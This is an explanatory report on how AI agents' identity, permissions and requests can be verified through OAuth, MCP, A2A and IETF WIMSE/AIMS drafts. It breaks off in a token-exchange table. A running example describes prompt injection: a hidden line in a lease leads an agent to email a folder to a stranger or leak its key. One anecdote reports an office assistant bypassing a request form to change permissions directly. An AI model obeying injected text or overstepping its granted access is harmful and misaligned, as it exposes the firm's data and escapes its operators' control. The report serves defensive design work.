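# Verifying the Behaviour of AI Agents at Protocol Level: What Standards Can Check and What They Cannot

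## What an agent sends, what a verifier sees, and what is being claimed

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and uses tools to carry it out until the task ends. Firms use agents to read documents, answer customers, write code and send messages, and the agents access systems that other companies run to do this work. The operator of a mail service that receives an agent's request has to decide what to believe about a program it did not write and cannot inspect, as does an auditor who later reads the agent's records. Both are verifiers, meaning parties that check claims about an agent.

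Protocol-level verification checks such claims using the messages an agent exchanges and the signed statements sent with them. The verifier needs no access to the model. The method comes from ordinary computer security, where websites, payment terminals and cloud software have relied on it for decades. The method is harder to apply to agents because a language model picks the action, and its output depends on whatever text it has just taken in.

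### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model does the planning and produces only output, usually text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The harness may also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval.

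Take a firm whose document agent has a narrow job. It reads one folder and emails documents from it to the firm's outside counsel. Another company runs the mail service. An employee types a request to send counsel the latest draft of a lease, and the job runs roughly like this:

| Step | Where it happens | Who outside the firm can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness assembles a prompt from the employee's request, the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools | The firm's systems | Nobody |
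| The harness sends the prompt to the model | Across a network, if the firm rents the model | The model's provider |
| The model computes an output that names a tool and its arguments | Inside the model | The provider sees the output |
| The harness fetches the lease from the folder | Across a network, if another company hosts the folder | The host |
| The harness adds the lease to the prompt and asks the model again | As for the first prompt | The model's provider |
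| The harness asks the mail service to send the lease to counsel | Across a network | The mail service, then counsel |
| The harness writes a log entry | The firm's systems | Nobody, unless the firm hands over the log |

The mail service receives one row of this table, the effect-setting arguments. These are the values that determine what the action does, in this case the recipient and the attachment. The service does not receive the prompt, the employee's request or the other files the agent opened. The model's provider can see much more, but the model turns the prompt into output through arithmetic on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably read a list of reasons from that arithmetic.

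That gap matters most when someone plants text in the folder. Suppose the landlord's side supplied the lease and hid an instruction in it to send the whole folder to a different address. The model receives the employee's request and the lease as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and material, so it may follow the hidden line, which is called prompt injection. If it does, the harness makes an ordinary call to the mail service, but with a different recipient and more attachments.

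A firm's own security staff have the same blind spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, its report warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and changes in model behaviour. Participants wanted records from the reasoning layer, within the loop. Such records would help the firm, but an outside verifier would still rely on the operator to produce them honestly.

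### Three protocols, and the mathematics under them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools. A tool server provides a list of its tools, with a description of each and the arguments it expects. The harness gives the model this list and, when the model's output selects a tool, sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that MCP relies on existing identity standards, chiefly OAuth, for authentication and delegating rights.

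Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card describing itself so that other agents can find it and send it tasks. If the firm's document agent handed its outgoing post to a separate mailing agent, A2A could carry the request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, find that A2A uses signatures to protect integrity but leaves every decision about identity and authorization to other protocols.

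Much of that work is done with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without holding that person's password. The program asks an authorization server for permission. The server consults the owner or a policy and issues an access token, which states or points to what the holder may do and for how long. The program attaches the token to each request, and the receiving service checks that the token is genuine, current and broad enough. Many tokens can be used by whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that any person or system that obtains a long-lived bearer token can present it. A valid bearer token is therefore decent evidence that somebody granted a permission, but much weaker evidence of who is using it.

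All of these systems use two pieces of mathematics. The first is a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A verifier who holds the hash of the lease can therefore tell whether a copy differs from the original, even by a comma.

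A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message m, the signer typically computes

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and sends m and s together. The verifier hashes the message it received and computes

Verify(public key, H(m), s),

which returns true or false. If the answer is true, someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The answer carries no information about whether the message is accurate, or whether a thief was holding the key. It does not even show that the message is fresh, because an old message and its signature verify just as well the second time, which is why protocols add timestamps and one-time numbers. Nor does a public key come with a name on it. A certificate supplies the name: it is a further signed statement, by a third party, that this key belongs to that name, and the verifier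 must then decide whether to trust the third party.

### Five claims about one email

Counsel now has an email with a lease attached. People who say that they have "verified the agent" behind it could mean any of five things:

1. *Identity*: the firm's document agent sent this email.
2. *Permission*: the agent held a grant, a permission from an authorization server, that covered this recipient and this attachment.
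3. *Provenance*: a particular version of the harness and a particular model produced the email.
4. *Record*: a log contains the email, and nobody has changed the entry since.
5. *Future conduct*: the agent will handle the next email properly.

The claims about identity, permission, provenance and the record concern facts that are settled once the email is sent and logged. In principle, a verifier can ask for evidence of each, such as a signature, a token, a signed measurement of the software, or a log entry to compare with another party's log. No such evidence exists for the claim about future conduct, because the prompt that will produce the next email does not exist yet, and neither may some of the documents that will go into it.

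One claim can hold while another fails. In the example of the hidden line in the lease, the email that sends the folder to a stranger comes from the real agent, running the real harness and model, and the log records it accurately. If the grant said only that the agent may send mail, the email was also permitted. If an employee instead copies the agent's key and sends counsel the right lease by hand, the content is correct but the identity claim is false.

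The second case is realistic. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that work for anyone who has them. With a shared key, the mail service cannot distinguish the document agent from the payroll script.

Even the question of which agent is acting has more than one answer. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of the model (its trained weights), the agent (its configuration, including standing instructions and tools), the workload (the process running on a particular machine) and the delegation (the authority it holds from a person or firm). One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A credential for a workload, they write, "authenticates the container and not the content". These distinctions are useful, but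 they are hard to reconcile with the survey's own definition of AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what observers see it do. That definition makes future conduct part of identity. A verifier that keeps identity and conduct separate can accept that an agent has passed an identity check without assuming anything about the next email it sends.

### Conforming to a protocol and conforming to a purpose

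A message conforms to a protocol when it has the fields, formats and signatures that the specification requires. A program can check this using the message, some public keys and a clock, and two competent verifiers will reach the same answer. Behaviour conforms to a purpose when it does what the person in charge wanted. In the example, that means sending the current lease to the right lawyer with nothing else attached. The employee's request states only part of that purpose, and the mail service receives neither the request nor the part left unstated.

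An agent could send two emails to a firm's outside counsel, one with the lease attached and the other with a memo from the same folder about replacing that counsel. Both emails are well formed, carry a valid token, and send a file from the only permitted folder to the only permitted recipient. If the verifier's rule depends only on those properties, the verifier must return the same verdict for both. More careful cryptography would not help it tell them apart, because the rule does not take the attachments' contents as input.

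The firm could narrow the rule so that the token covers one named file, and the check would then catch the memo. But somebody would have to name the file before each email, and the firm bought an agent largely to avoid that. Booth and colleagues ask how to set "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions a task needs, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need to take. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A field for intent would give the verifier more to read, but the same model whose choice is in doubt would normally write the text, and a signature on the field would show only that nobody had altered it.

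An agent can depart from its assigned purpose without any attacker being involved. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. This is one anecdote from a writer arguing for tighter grants of authority, but it shows that identifying the user through a sign-in does not determine what the assistant should do with the request.

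### Who writes the rules

The documents that govern these checks differ widely in status. The least formal are Internet-Drafts, working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's core standards. Anyone may submit one, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF's best-known proposal on agent identity, AIMS, was an individually submitted Internet-Draft when Otsuka and colleagues assessed it. Published standards such as OAuth 2.0 have been reviewed and approved. No law requires firms to adopt them, but software that ignores them cannot work with software that follows them. MCP and A2A are open specifications that their own projects maintain. MCP's authorization rules follow OAuth 2.1, which Booth and colleagues still describe as a draft.

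Guidance from a body like NIST is advisory, though contracts and audits often include it. Law is binding, and the EU AI Act, for example, requires logging for high-risk systems. Few laws deal specifically with agents. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no US federal law on AI identity.

Their survey also gives the most compact summary of how far the technical documents have got. It rates ten of them on what they contribute to identifying, authorizing and governing agents. "Available" means ready for production, "partial" means there are structural gaps, "fails" means the architecture is wrong, and "directional" means the concept is sound but there are no instructions for building anything.

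| Document | What it is for | Verdict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE/SPIFFE | Credentials for running software | Available | Covers identity, not authorization |
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegated permission | Partial | No chains of delegation; scopes do not map to agent skills |
| MCP | Agent to tool | Partial | Leaves identity out by design |
| A2A | Agent to agent | Partial | Gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
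| OpenID agentic AI proposals | Agents acting on a user's behalf | Partial | The method for asking a person's consent cannot scale |
| IETF AIMS | An architecture built from existing standards | Partial | Draft with security sections unwritten |
| SAML | Single sign-on | Fails | Assumes a person at a browser |
| eIDAS 2.0 | EU digital identity wallets | Infrastructure for humans | Serves citizens, not agents |
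| NIST's concept paper | Agent identity in enterprises | Directional | No implementation guidance |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | A list of security risks | Directional | No identity protocol |

Authentication is rated the most mature function. Authorization works for a single hop, from the firm to its document agent. If that agent passes the lease to a translation agent, which passes it to a mailing agent, the mail service has no deployed standard for verifying the chain back to the employee. Governance work mostly consists of naming problems. These judgements come from reading documents, not testing products, and one of them looks generous. *Back to the Future* lists SPIFFE among the foundations already in place but puts WIMSE, which shares SPIFFE's row in the table, among the standards still emerging.

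### NIST's work in 2026

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three strands as industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The motive is commercial as well as protective, since NIST argued that unless people have confidence in agents and agents can work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

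The concept paper by Booth and colleagues appeared the same month from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems out of commercial products. It proposes a project on identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the users they act for, logging what they do and tracking the data that goes into them. Much of the paper consists of questions, two of which bear directly on the document agent: how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to limit the damage once a prompt injection has succeeded. The paper confines the first effort to enterprises and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, so it does not cover outside counsel's mail server receiving a message from an agent that nobody there has ever registered.

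Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said the response came to around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The August blog post drew on them to list familiar bad habits: people give agents their own passwords, developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files, and users who face too many approval prompts click "allow" without reading. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

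*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for the project. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable; and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This is a sensible response to a model nobody can predict, since it limits the harm from a bad choice without anyone having to foresee it. The tenets now cover consumer as well as enterprise uses, and NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

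ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October NIST also issued, with the NSA and CISA, ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which agents take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls. An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, which is why NCCoE's project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In mid-November that page offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with worked implementations, but it had not yet published the draft project description that should precede the guide.

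## Proving which agent is calling

Before the mail service considers the document agent's request, it has to know which program is calling, and a shared API key cannot identify the program. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete proposal for a better method. Six engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote this Internet-Draft, and they call the arrangement an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS).

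AIMS treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for software running for a particular purpose. It applies standards that cloud companies already use for workloads and adds no new protocol. These standards form a stack in which each layer relies on those below it. The agent's identifier is at the bottom, followed by credentials, the systems that issue them, authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack, and AIMS leaves their content to each organisation. Proving which agent is calling requires only the layers up to authentication.

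### From personal draft to working-group document

Kasselman and colleagues announced the draft's first version on 2 March 2026. In June they presented it to WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), the IETF working group that writes standards for naming and authenticating workloads. Pieter Kasselman, the draft's first author, chairs the group with Justin Richer. The minutes, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support and some doubts. Yaron Sheffer, who co-writes WIMSE's drafts on credentials and HTTP signatures, said the document felt more like a "shopping list of standards". Richer asked what it means in practice for an agent to look like a workload.

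The group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By 9 September, the IETF's record showed that a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the July text, version 03. The adopted draft is a starting point that the group can still rewrite, and version 03 was intended only for "informational" status, which is weaker than standard status.

Several of the underlying specifications are also unfinished. In early September, the WIMSE draft on HTTP signatures was in its last call for comments, and discussion of a new version of the draft on proof tokens continued on the working group's mailing list (IETF, 2026). Otsuka and colleagues had marked AIMS down for unwritten security sections. Version 03 of AIMS has a security section, but it is short and mostly refers to the advice in other specifications.

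### A name, a check and a credential

Under version 03 every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier. This is a URI, a structured name that looks rather like a web address. The established kind is a SPIFFE ID, from an open framework that companies already use in production. For the document agent it could be

`spiffe://firm.example/agents/document`

Here `firm.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems under one set of security controls, and the rest identifies the workload inside it. The identifier must stay the same as long as the workload identity exists, so that permissions and logs can refer to it. The identifier alone doesn't prove who is calling, because anyone can type it.

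The agent therefore needs a credential, which ties the name to a key. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a separate draft from two engineers at Huawei, break the issuing of one into four steps:

1. The agent sends a public key to a local proxy, along with a signature that it made with the matching private key.
2. The proxy gathers evidence about the agent from the operating system and hardware, and forwards everything to an identity server.
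3. The server checks the evidence and issues a signed credential.
4. The proxy passes the credential back to the agent.

The signature in the first step stops a program from obtaining a credential for a public key whose private half belongs to somebody else.

The value of the check on the agent depends on the issuer. Kasselman and colleagues call this check posture assessment and require no particular method. It may use hardware evidence, software measurements, the platform's record of where the workload runs, or only the operator's word. Two issuers can therefore produce credentials of the same form after checks of very different strictness. Including the evidence in the credential is optional, and without it the mail service has to find out how each issuer checks agents to know how strict the check was.

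The credential can be an X.509 certificate, the format that websites use, or a Workload Identity Token (WIT), a compact piece of signed text. Both contain the identifier, the agent's public key and an expiry time. The authors recommend short lifetimes. If a thief copies the agent's private key ten minutes after a one-hour credential is issued, they have fifty minutes to use it, unless the theft also lets them renew the credential. A short lifetime also makes it simple to retire an agent, because the firm can stop renewing the credential and every service will soon refuse it without being notified.

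A static API key has none of these properties. Kasselman and colleagues call it an "antipattern" for agent identity because it carries no identity, isn't cryptographically tied to its holder, usually lasts a long time and is awkward to replace. The caller also has to send the key itself with every request, whereas a caller with a private key sends only signatures. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, an essay defending the draft he co-wrote, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads log in to their platforms without static keys. That shows the approach works at large companies, but not how many of their customers have switched.

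However, AIMS still allows a short-lived bearer credential, the SPIFFE format called JWT-SVID.

### Three ways to prove possession of the key

With the other formats, the agent has to show that it controls the private key that matches its credential. AIMS offers three methods.

Mutual TLS works at the level of the connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally requires only the server to present a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and signs a record of the opening exchange. That record includes fresh random values from both sides, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier connection. However, large services often put a proxy or load balancer in front of their servers. The agent's connection ends there and a new one begins, so the server that sends the email receives only the proxy's identity unless the proxy passes on the agent's.

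A Workload Proof Token travels with the request, so it passes through the proxy intact. The agent signs this small token, which contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's WIT. The format also suits systems that do not use HTTP, such as message queues. But the fields that Kasselman and colleagues list do not include a hash of the request's body. If a dishonest proxy changed the address in the document agent's request, the unchanged token would still verify.

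HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a published IETF standard, can close that gap. The agent chooses parts of a web request and signs them together. The WIMSE profile requires the signature to cover certain parts, including a hash of the body.

### One signed request, field by field

Suppose the document agent asks the mail service to send the lease to counsel, and its harness signs the request. The mail service receives the following:

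| Field | Value in the example | What the mail service does | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential (WIT) | The agent's identifier and public key, expiry at 10:30, the issuer's signature | Verifies the issuer's signature with a key it already trusts, and checks the expiry | A caller invents a name or uses an expired credential |
| Method | POST | Uses the method it actually received when checking the signature | A proxy changes the type of operation |
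| Request target | /messages/send | Uses the path it actually received | A proxy diverts the request to another function of the service |
| Authority | mail.example | Confirms that this is its own name | Another service relays a request that it received from the agent |
| Content digest | A hash of the body | Hashes the body it received and compares | A proxy changes the recipient or the attachment |
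| Created and expires | 10:02 and 10:03 | Compares both with its clock | Somebody replays the request later |
| Nonce | A random number for one use | Refuses the request if it has seen the number before | Somebody replays the request within the minute |
| Signature | s | Verifies s with the public key in the credential | A caller without the private key copies the credential |

To check the signature, the mail service rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed. It writes one line for each signed part, in the order the agent listed them, and ends with a line containing the list itself, the times and the nonce. Call this text b. The service accepts the proof only if

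Verify(issuer's public key, H(credential contents), issuer's signature) = true

H(body received) = content digest

Verify(agent's public key, H(b), s) = true

and the times and the nonce also pass. Because the list of signed parts is itself in b, an attacker cannot quietly drop the digest from the list and then change the body.

Kasselman and colleagues warn that the request target usually covers only the path and query, so the host's name is unprotected unless the agent also signs the authority field. Suppose the agent also uses an archive service whose requests have the same form and path. If the agent leaves the authority unsigned, a dishonest archive could forward one of its requests to the mail service. The signature would verify, the request would be recent, and the nonce would be new to the mail service. In a Workload Proof Token, the field naming the intended recipient provides the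 same protection as a signed authority field.

Once all of these checks pass, the mail service has verified that nobody changed counsel's address after the harness signed the request. The checks don't cover whether the harness should have signed that address, which depends on the model.

### Keeping the key away from the model

Version 03 flatly prohibits giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. Sheffer had asked for such a rule in a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) quoted and answered on the WIMSE mailing list in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. Sheffer reasoned that the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection. The model can copy a key in its prompt like any other text, so an attacker could hide an instruction in the lease telling it to put the key in an email.

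The rule works well against theft because, if only the harness can reach the key, no wording in the lease can make the model reveal it. Kasselman and colleagues say the rule also prevents the model from using the credentials, but this is true only in a narrow sense. If the model outputs an instruction to send the folder to a stranger, a harness that follows the instruction will sign the request, and the attacker benefits from the key without seeing it.

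Bu proposed a stronger design, in which a separate component would handle signing and all other work with credentials. It would take a narrow request from the model's side and could refuse it. How well this protects against the hidden line depends on the component's policy. The component could easily refuse an unknown recipient, but if the hidden line led the agent to request that the wrong document be sent to the right lawyer, the component would need a rule about documents to refuse.

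### Agents that arrive from elsewhere

Everything so far assumes that the mail service already trusts the firm's issuer. An online shop usually has no such arrangement when a stranger's agent visits, and even an agent used inside a firm may be someone else's product. Sheffer objected that the workload model is much better suited to software that an organisation builds and runs itself than to agents it buys or rents. The buyer may be unable to inspect such an agent, install credentials in it or control when its identity ends.

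Web Bot Auth, which another IETF group is developing, is meant for bots on the open web. In the group's initial design, a bot's operator publishes public keys under its own domain name. The bot signs its requests using HTTP Message Signatures and indicates where the keys are, and the site fetches them and checks the signature. This improves on the usual practice, in which a bot is identified by a line of text that any other program can copy.

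*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an engineer at Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that run agents for customers. The platform has a separate issuer for each customer account and gives each agent an opaque identifier that it never assigns to another agent. A service decides once whether to trust the issuer, using its published keys.

Ni and Liu want the credential to name both the agent and its owner. The owner, which may be a person, a device or an automated policy, signs the request for the credential, and the identity server then binds both names and both keys together. They concede that a compromised agent might persuade a human owner to sign.

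| Scheme | Who vouches for the caller | What a valid proof tells the service | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Nobody | The caller has a key that belongs to some account | Which program is calling |
| AIMS with a WIMSE credential | The firm's issuer | Which workload in the firm's trust domain is calling | Possibly which running copy |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the domain with the keys | Which operator's bot is calling | Which user it serves, and why it came |
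| Workload Authorization Grant | The hosting platform | Which agent in a customer's account is calling | What the agent is for, since its identifier is opaque |
| Credential naming the owner | The identity server and the owner | Which agent is calling, and who approved its credential | Whether the owner approved this request |

Naming schemes help programs find agents. *AINS* (Van de Meent, 2026), for example, proposes a name service that the firm's agent could use to find a translation agent. When a program calls and claims to be that translation agent, the firm still needs a signature that matches a key it has reason to trust.

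### The same proof before and after an injection

A valid proof supports the claim that something able to use a particular private key signed this request, and that a named issuer had bound that key to this name. This can fail if the issuer checked the wrong workload or a thief copied the key. Neither problem is specific to AI, and security engineers have long dealt with both.

The agent's requests still verify after it opens the lease containing the hidden instruction. If the issuer signs the agent's credential at 10:00 and the agent opens the lease at 10:05, its requests verify under the same name and key at both 10:04 and 10:06. The identity claim is true both times. The verifier's calculation uses the credential, the request, the signature, the clock and the list of old nonces, but not the prompt.

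A change to the agent's standing instructions can also go unnoticed. If the firm tells the agent to summarise documents before sending them, its behaviour changes, but its name may well stay the same because names in AIMS are meant to be stable. An issuer could treat the instructions as part of the agent's configuration and withhold the next credential when they change. Version 03 allows this but doesn't require it, and its posture checks happen when the issuer creates or renews a credential. Sheffer suggested putting fresh evidence into individual signed messages, which would shorten the interval between checks. But evidence about the configuration would not show what the agent had just read in a lease.

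The WIMSE group's charter, which appears in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, puts static software identities and provenance out of scope, so the group's work is unlikely to provide a fuller answer about the software itself.

An agent's identifier may not show which copy of the agent is calling. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026), a workload may comprise "one or more running instances". The firm could run fifty copies of the document agent under one identifier, each handling a different employee's request. If one copy has read the poisoned lease, the mail service cannot use the identifier to tell it from the other forty-nine. Separate keys would help if somebody recorded which copy held which key. Separate identifiers would also distinguish the copies, but the service would then see many identifiers with no history.

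### Revocation and accountability

AIMS's designers know that an agent's conduct is hard to predict. Lombardo lists this among the differences between agents and other workloads, because an agent decides which tools to call, and in what order, through reasoning that happens only after the firm has deployed it. He argues that this makes identity more urgent, since an agent without properly bound credentials is "essentially a privileged insider with no audit trail". Kasselman told the working group in June that nobody can reason about authorization before solving identity.

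They are right about the order of work. Suppose the agent does send the folder to a stranger. If it shares an API key with the payroll script, the mail service can't block the agent without also stopping the payroll messages. With separate identities, the service can block the agent alone, while the firm stops renewing the agent's credential and searches its records for everything else the agent sent.

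But these benefits come only after the first bad email. Revocation also blocks a name, and the name may not identify what caused the mistake. If the cause was the text in the lease, a replacement agent with a clean identity could open the same file and make the same mistake. And if fifty copies share the name and only one made the mistake, blocking the name also stops the other forty-nine.

Retiring an agent also needs more attention. Sheffer pointed out that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not withdrawing them, and that investigators may need to look up a retired agent's identifier long afterwards. Version 03 still describes only issue and renewal as the phases of provisioning.

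Accountability also requires somebody who can answer for the agent. The mail service can trace a signature to a key, then to a name and an issuer, and possibly to the firm using the agent. The firm can investigate, pay compensation or change how it uses the agent, so an identity is most useful when it is tied to a contract or a known owner. Ni and Liu's proposal to name the owner in the credential is useful for that reason, particularly between companies.

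If the agent signed a hash of the request body, the mail service can keep the request and later show the firm which recipient and attachment were signed with its agent's key. With mutual TLS alone, the service authenticated the connection but has no signature over the email, so in a dispute about the recipient it would have to rely on its own records.

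## Proving that an action was permitted

The mail service can now verify that the document agent signed a request, but it still has to decide whether the agent may send email for this employee. Under OAuth, the agent presents an access token as evidence that it has permission. How much the token proves depends on how the agent got it and what the authorization server put in it.

### From the employee's approval to the mail service

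Suppose the mail service offers its functions through MCP and the agent has never used it before. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the July 2026 specification that deals with permission, builds on OAuth's authorization code flow:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The mail service refuses it and replies with the address of a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
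2. The harness reads that document, then the authorization server's description of its own addresses and features.
3. The harness identifies itself, preferably with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the program.
4. The harness picks a random secret v and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The request includes H(v), the mail service's address and a scope, which is a short label for a kind of access, such as `mail.send`.
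5. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
6. The harness sends the code and v to the authorization server, which hashes v, compares the result with the value from step 4 and issues an access token.
7. The harness repeats its original request with the token attached.

The secret v protects the code on its way through the browser, because a thief who copies the code cannot redeem it without v. This technique is called PKCE. Kasselman and colleagues add that in step 6 the agent should authenticate with its own credential instead of a fixed secret, so that the authorization server can identify the agent collecting the token.

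The token is often a signed piece of text made up of fields called claims. For the document agent it might contain these:

| Claim | Value in the example | What the mail service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `https://auth.firm.example` | It trusts this authorization server, whose signature verifies |
| Subject (`sub`) | The employee's account | The account exists and may send mail |
| Client (`client_id`) | The document agent's identifier | It accepts requests from this agent |
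| Audience (`aud`) | `https://mail.example` | This is its own address |
| Scope (`scope`) | `mail.send` | The scope covers the operation |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | The time has not passed |

Other tokens are only reference numbers, and the service asks the authorization server for the claims behind them. In both cases, the mail service accepts the request if the token is genuine and

aud = `https://mail.example`

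current time < exp

`mail.send` ∈ scope

and if its own policy allows the combination of employee and agent. Because the subject and the client are separate claims, the service can let the employee write to anyone while holding her agent to a shorter list. Without such a policy, the recipient and the attachment appear nowhere in the calculation.

An agent that runs without a user present, such as one that files documents overnight, can obtain a token on its own behalf. That token is evidence of the firm's policy but not of any employee's consent. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and a tool server running on the same machine as the agent gets its credentials from its local environment instead of through MCP's authorization steps, so an agent's use of MCP is not evidence that anyone gave it permission.

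### What MCP changed in July 2026

The July revision kept this sequence and tightened it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and no new authorization concepts. The one with the clearest security purpose deals with mix-up attacks.

An agent may use many tool servers, each with its own authorization server. If an attacker runs one of those authorization servers, a mix-up can go like this:

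1. The harness starts a login at the attacker's authorization server.
2. That server passes the employee's browser on to the firm's real authorization server, copying H(v) into the request. The employee sees a familiar page and approves.
3. The real server returns a code to the harness.
4. The harness has the login on record as the attacker's, so it sends the code and v to the attacker.

The attacker can now exchange the code and the PKCE secret v for a token that gives access to the employee's mail, unless the real server also requires proof that the requester holds the agent's key. PKCE does not prevent this, because the harness sends v to the same wrong address as the code.

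Under the new rule, the harness must record which issuer it expects before it opens the browser. If the response names an issuer, the harness must compare the two names, character for character, before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the harness expected the attacker's server but the response names the firm's, so the login stops. In *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the rule, Lauber (2026) considered giving each authorization server a separate return address instead. That would not work with the descriptions that programs now publish at their own web addresses, because a fixed document cannot list every server in advance.

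The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) says this closes the mix-up hole. It does so only if the real authorization server includes its name in the response, which the specification recommends but does not yet require. If the name is missing and the server on record never advertised that it would include one, the harness proceeds. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

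The other changes matter less to an attacker:

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Clients may not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another | One server receives a credential that belongs with a different server |
| Published client descriptions replace automatic registration, which MCP will later remove | Authorization servers store a record for every program that ever connects |
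| Clients that still register automatically declare whether they are web or desktop programs | Servers wrongly reject desktop programs |
| Clients keep their earlier scopes when they ask for more | Agents lose permissions halfway through a job |

Under the rule about keeping earlier scopes, when a service refuses a request because the token is too narrow, the harness asks for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one. This process, called step-up authorization, saves the employee from approving the same access twice, but an agent that works for weeks may end up with a token that covers every scope it has ever needed.

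The check on the audience claim is older. WorkOS (2026), a vendor, points out that since June 2025 MCP clients have had to name the service they want a token for, though many implementations still don't. The check stops a dishonest tool server from taking a token the agent sent it and using that token at the mail service. MCP servers also must not pass a client's token on to another service and must obtain their own instead.

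### A confirmation and a grant

Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to click a button marked "Send". Under Section 10.7 of the AIMS draft, this click is not authorization by itself. The harness must use it to obtain a grant from the authorization server before the agent accesses anything protected.

The mail service never receives the employee's click, which happens in a window that the harness controls. A faulty or compromised harness could send the email without the click, or show the employee one address and use another. A grant, however, comes from a server outside the agent, and the mail service can check that server's signature.

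Kasselman and colleagues suggest obtaining the grant through a protocol called CIBA. The harness requests approval from the authorization server, which sends a notification to the employee's phone, where the employee approves or refuses. They acknowledge that CIBA fits badly when approval becomes necessary mid-task, because only the client can start the exchange.

Since July, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let a tool server interrupt a call to return a question, such as whether to delete three files. The harness collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. This is a useful guard against mistakes, and Supabase, a database company, has said it wants to use it before running queries that delete data. But the server receives the answer from the harness, so it can't verify that a person gave it.

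Moving the approval to the employee's phone isn't enough if the resulting token is too broad. Suppose the phone shows the lease and counsel's address, the employee approves, and the authorization server issues a token for `mail.send` that lasts an hour. The agent can then send any number of other emails until the token expires, even though the employee approved only one.

### Three hops from the employee

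Suppose the lease goes through a translation agent and a mailing agent on its way to the mail service. If each agent forwarded the same token, each could use it for everything the token allowed. OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) avoids this. An agent presents the token it received to the authorization server and gets back a new one for the next service in the chain.

| Token | Who presents it | Subject | Audience | Scope |
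|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Document agent | The employee | Translation agent | `translate`, `mail.send` |
| T2 | Translation agent | The employee | Mailing agent | `mail.send` |
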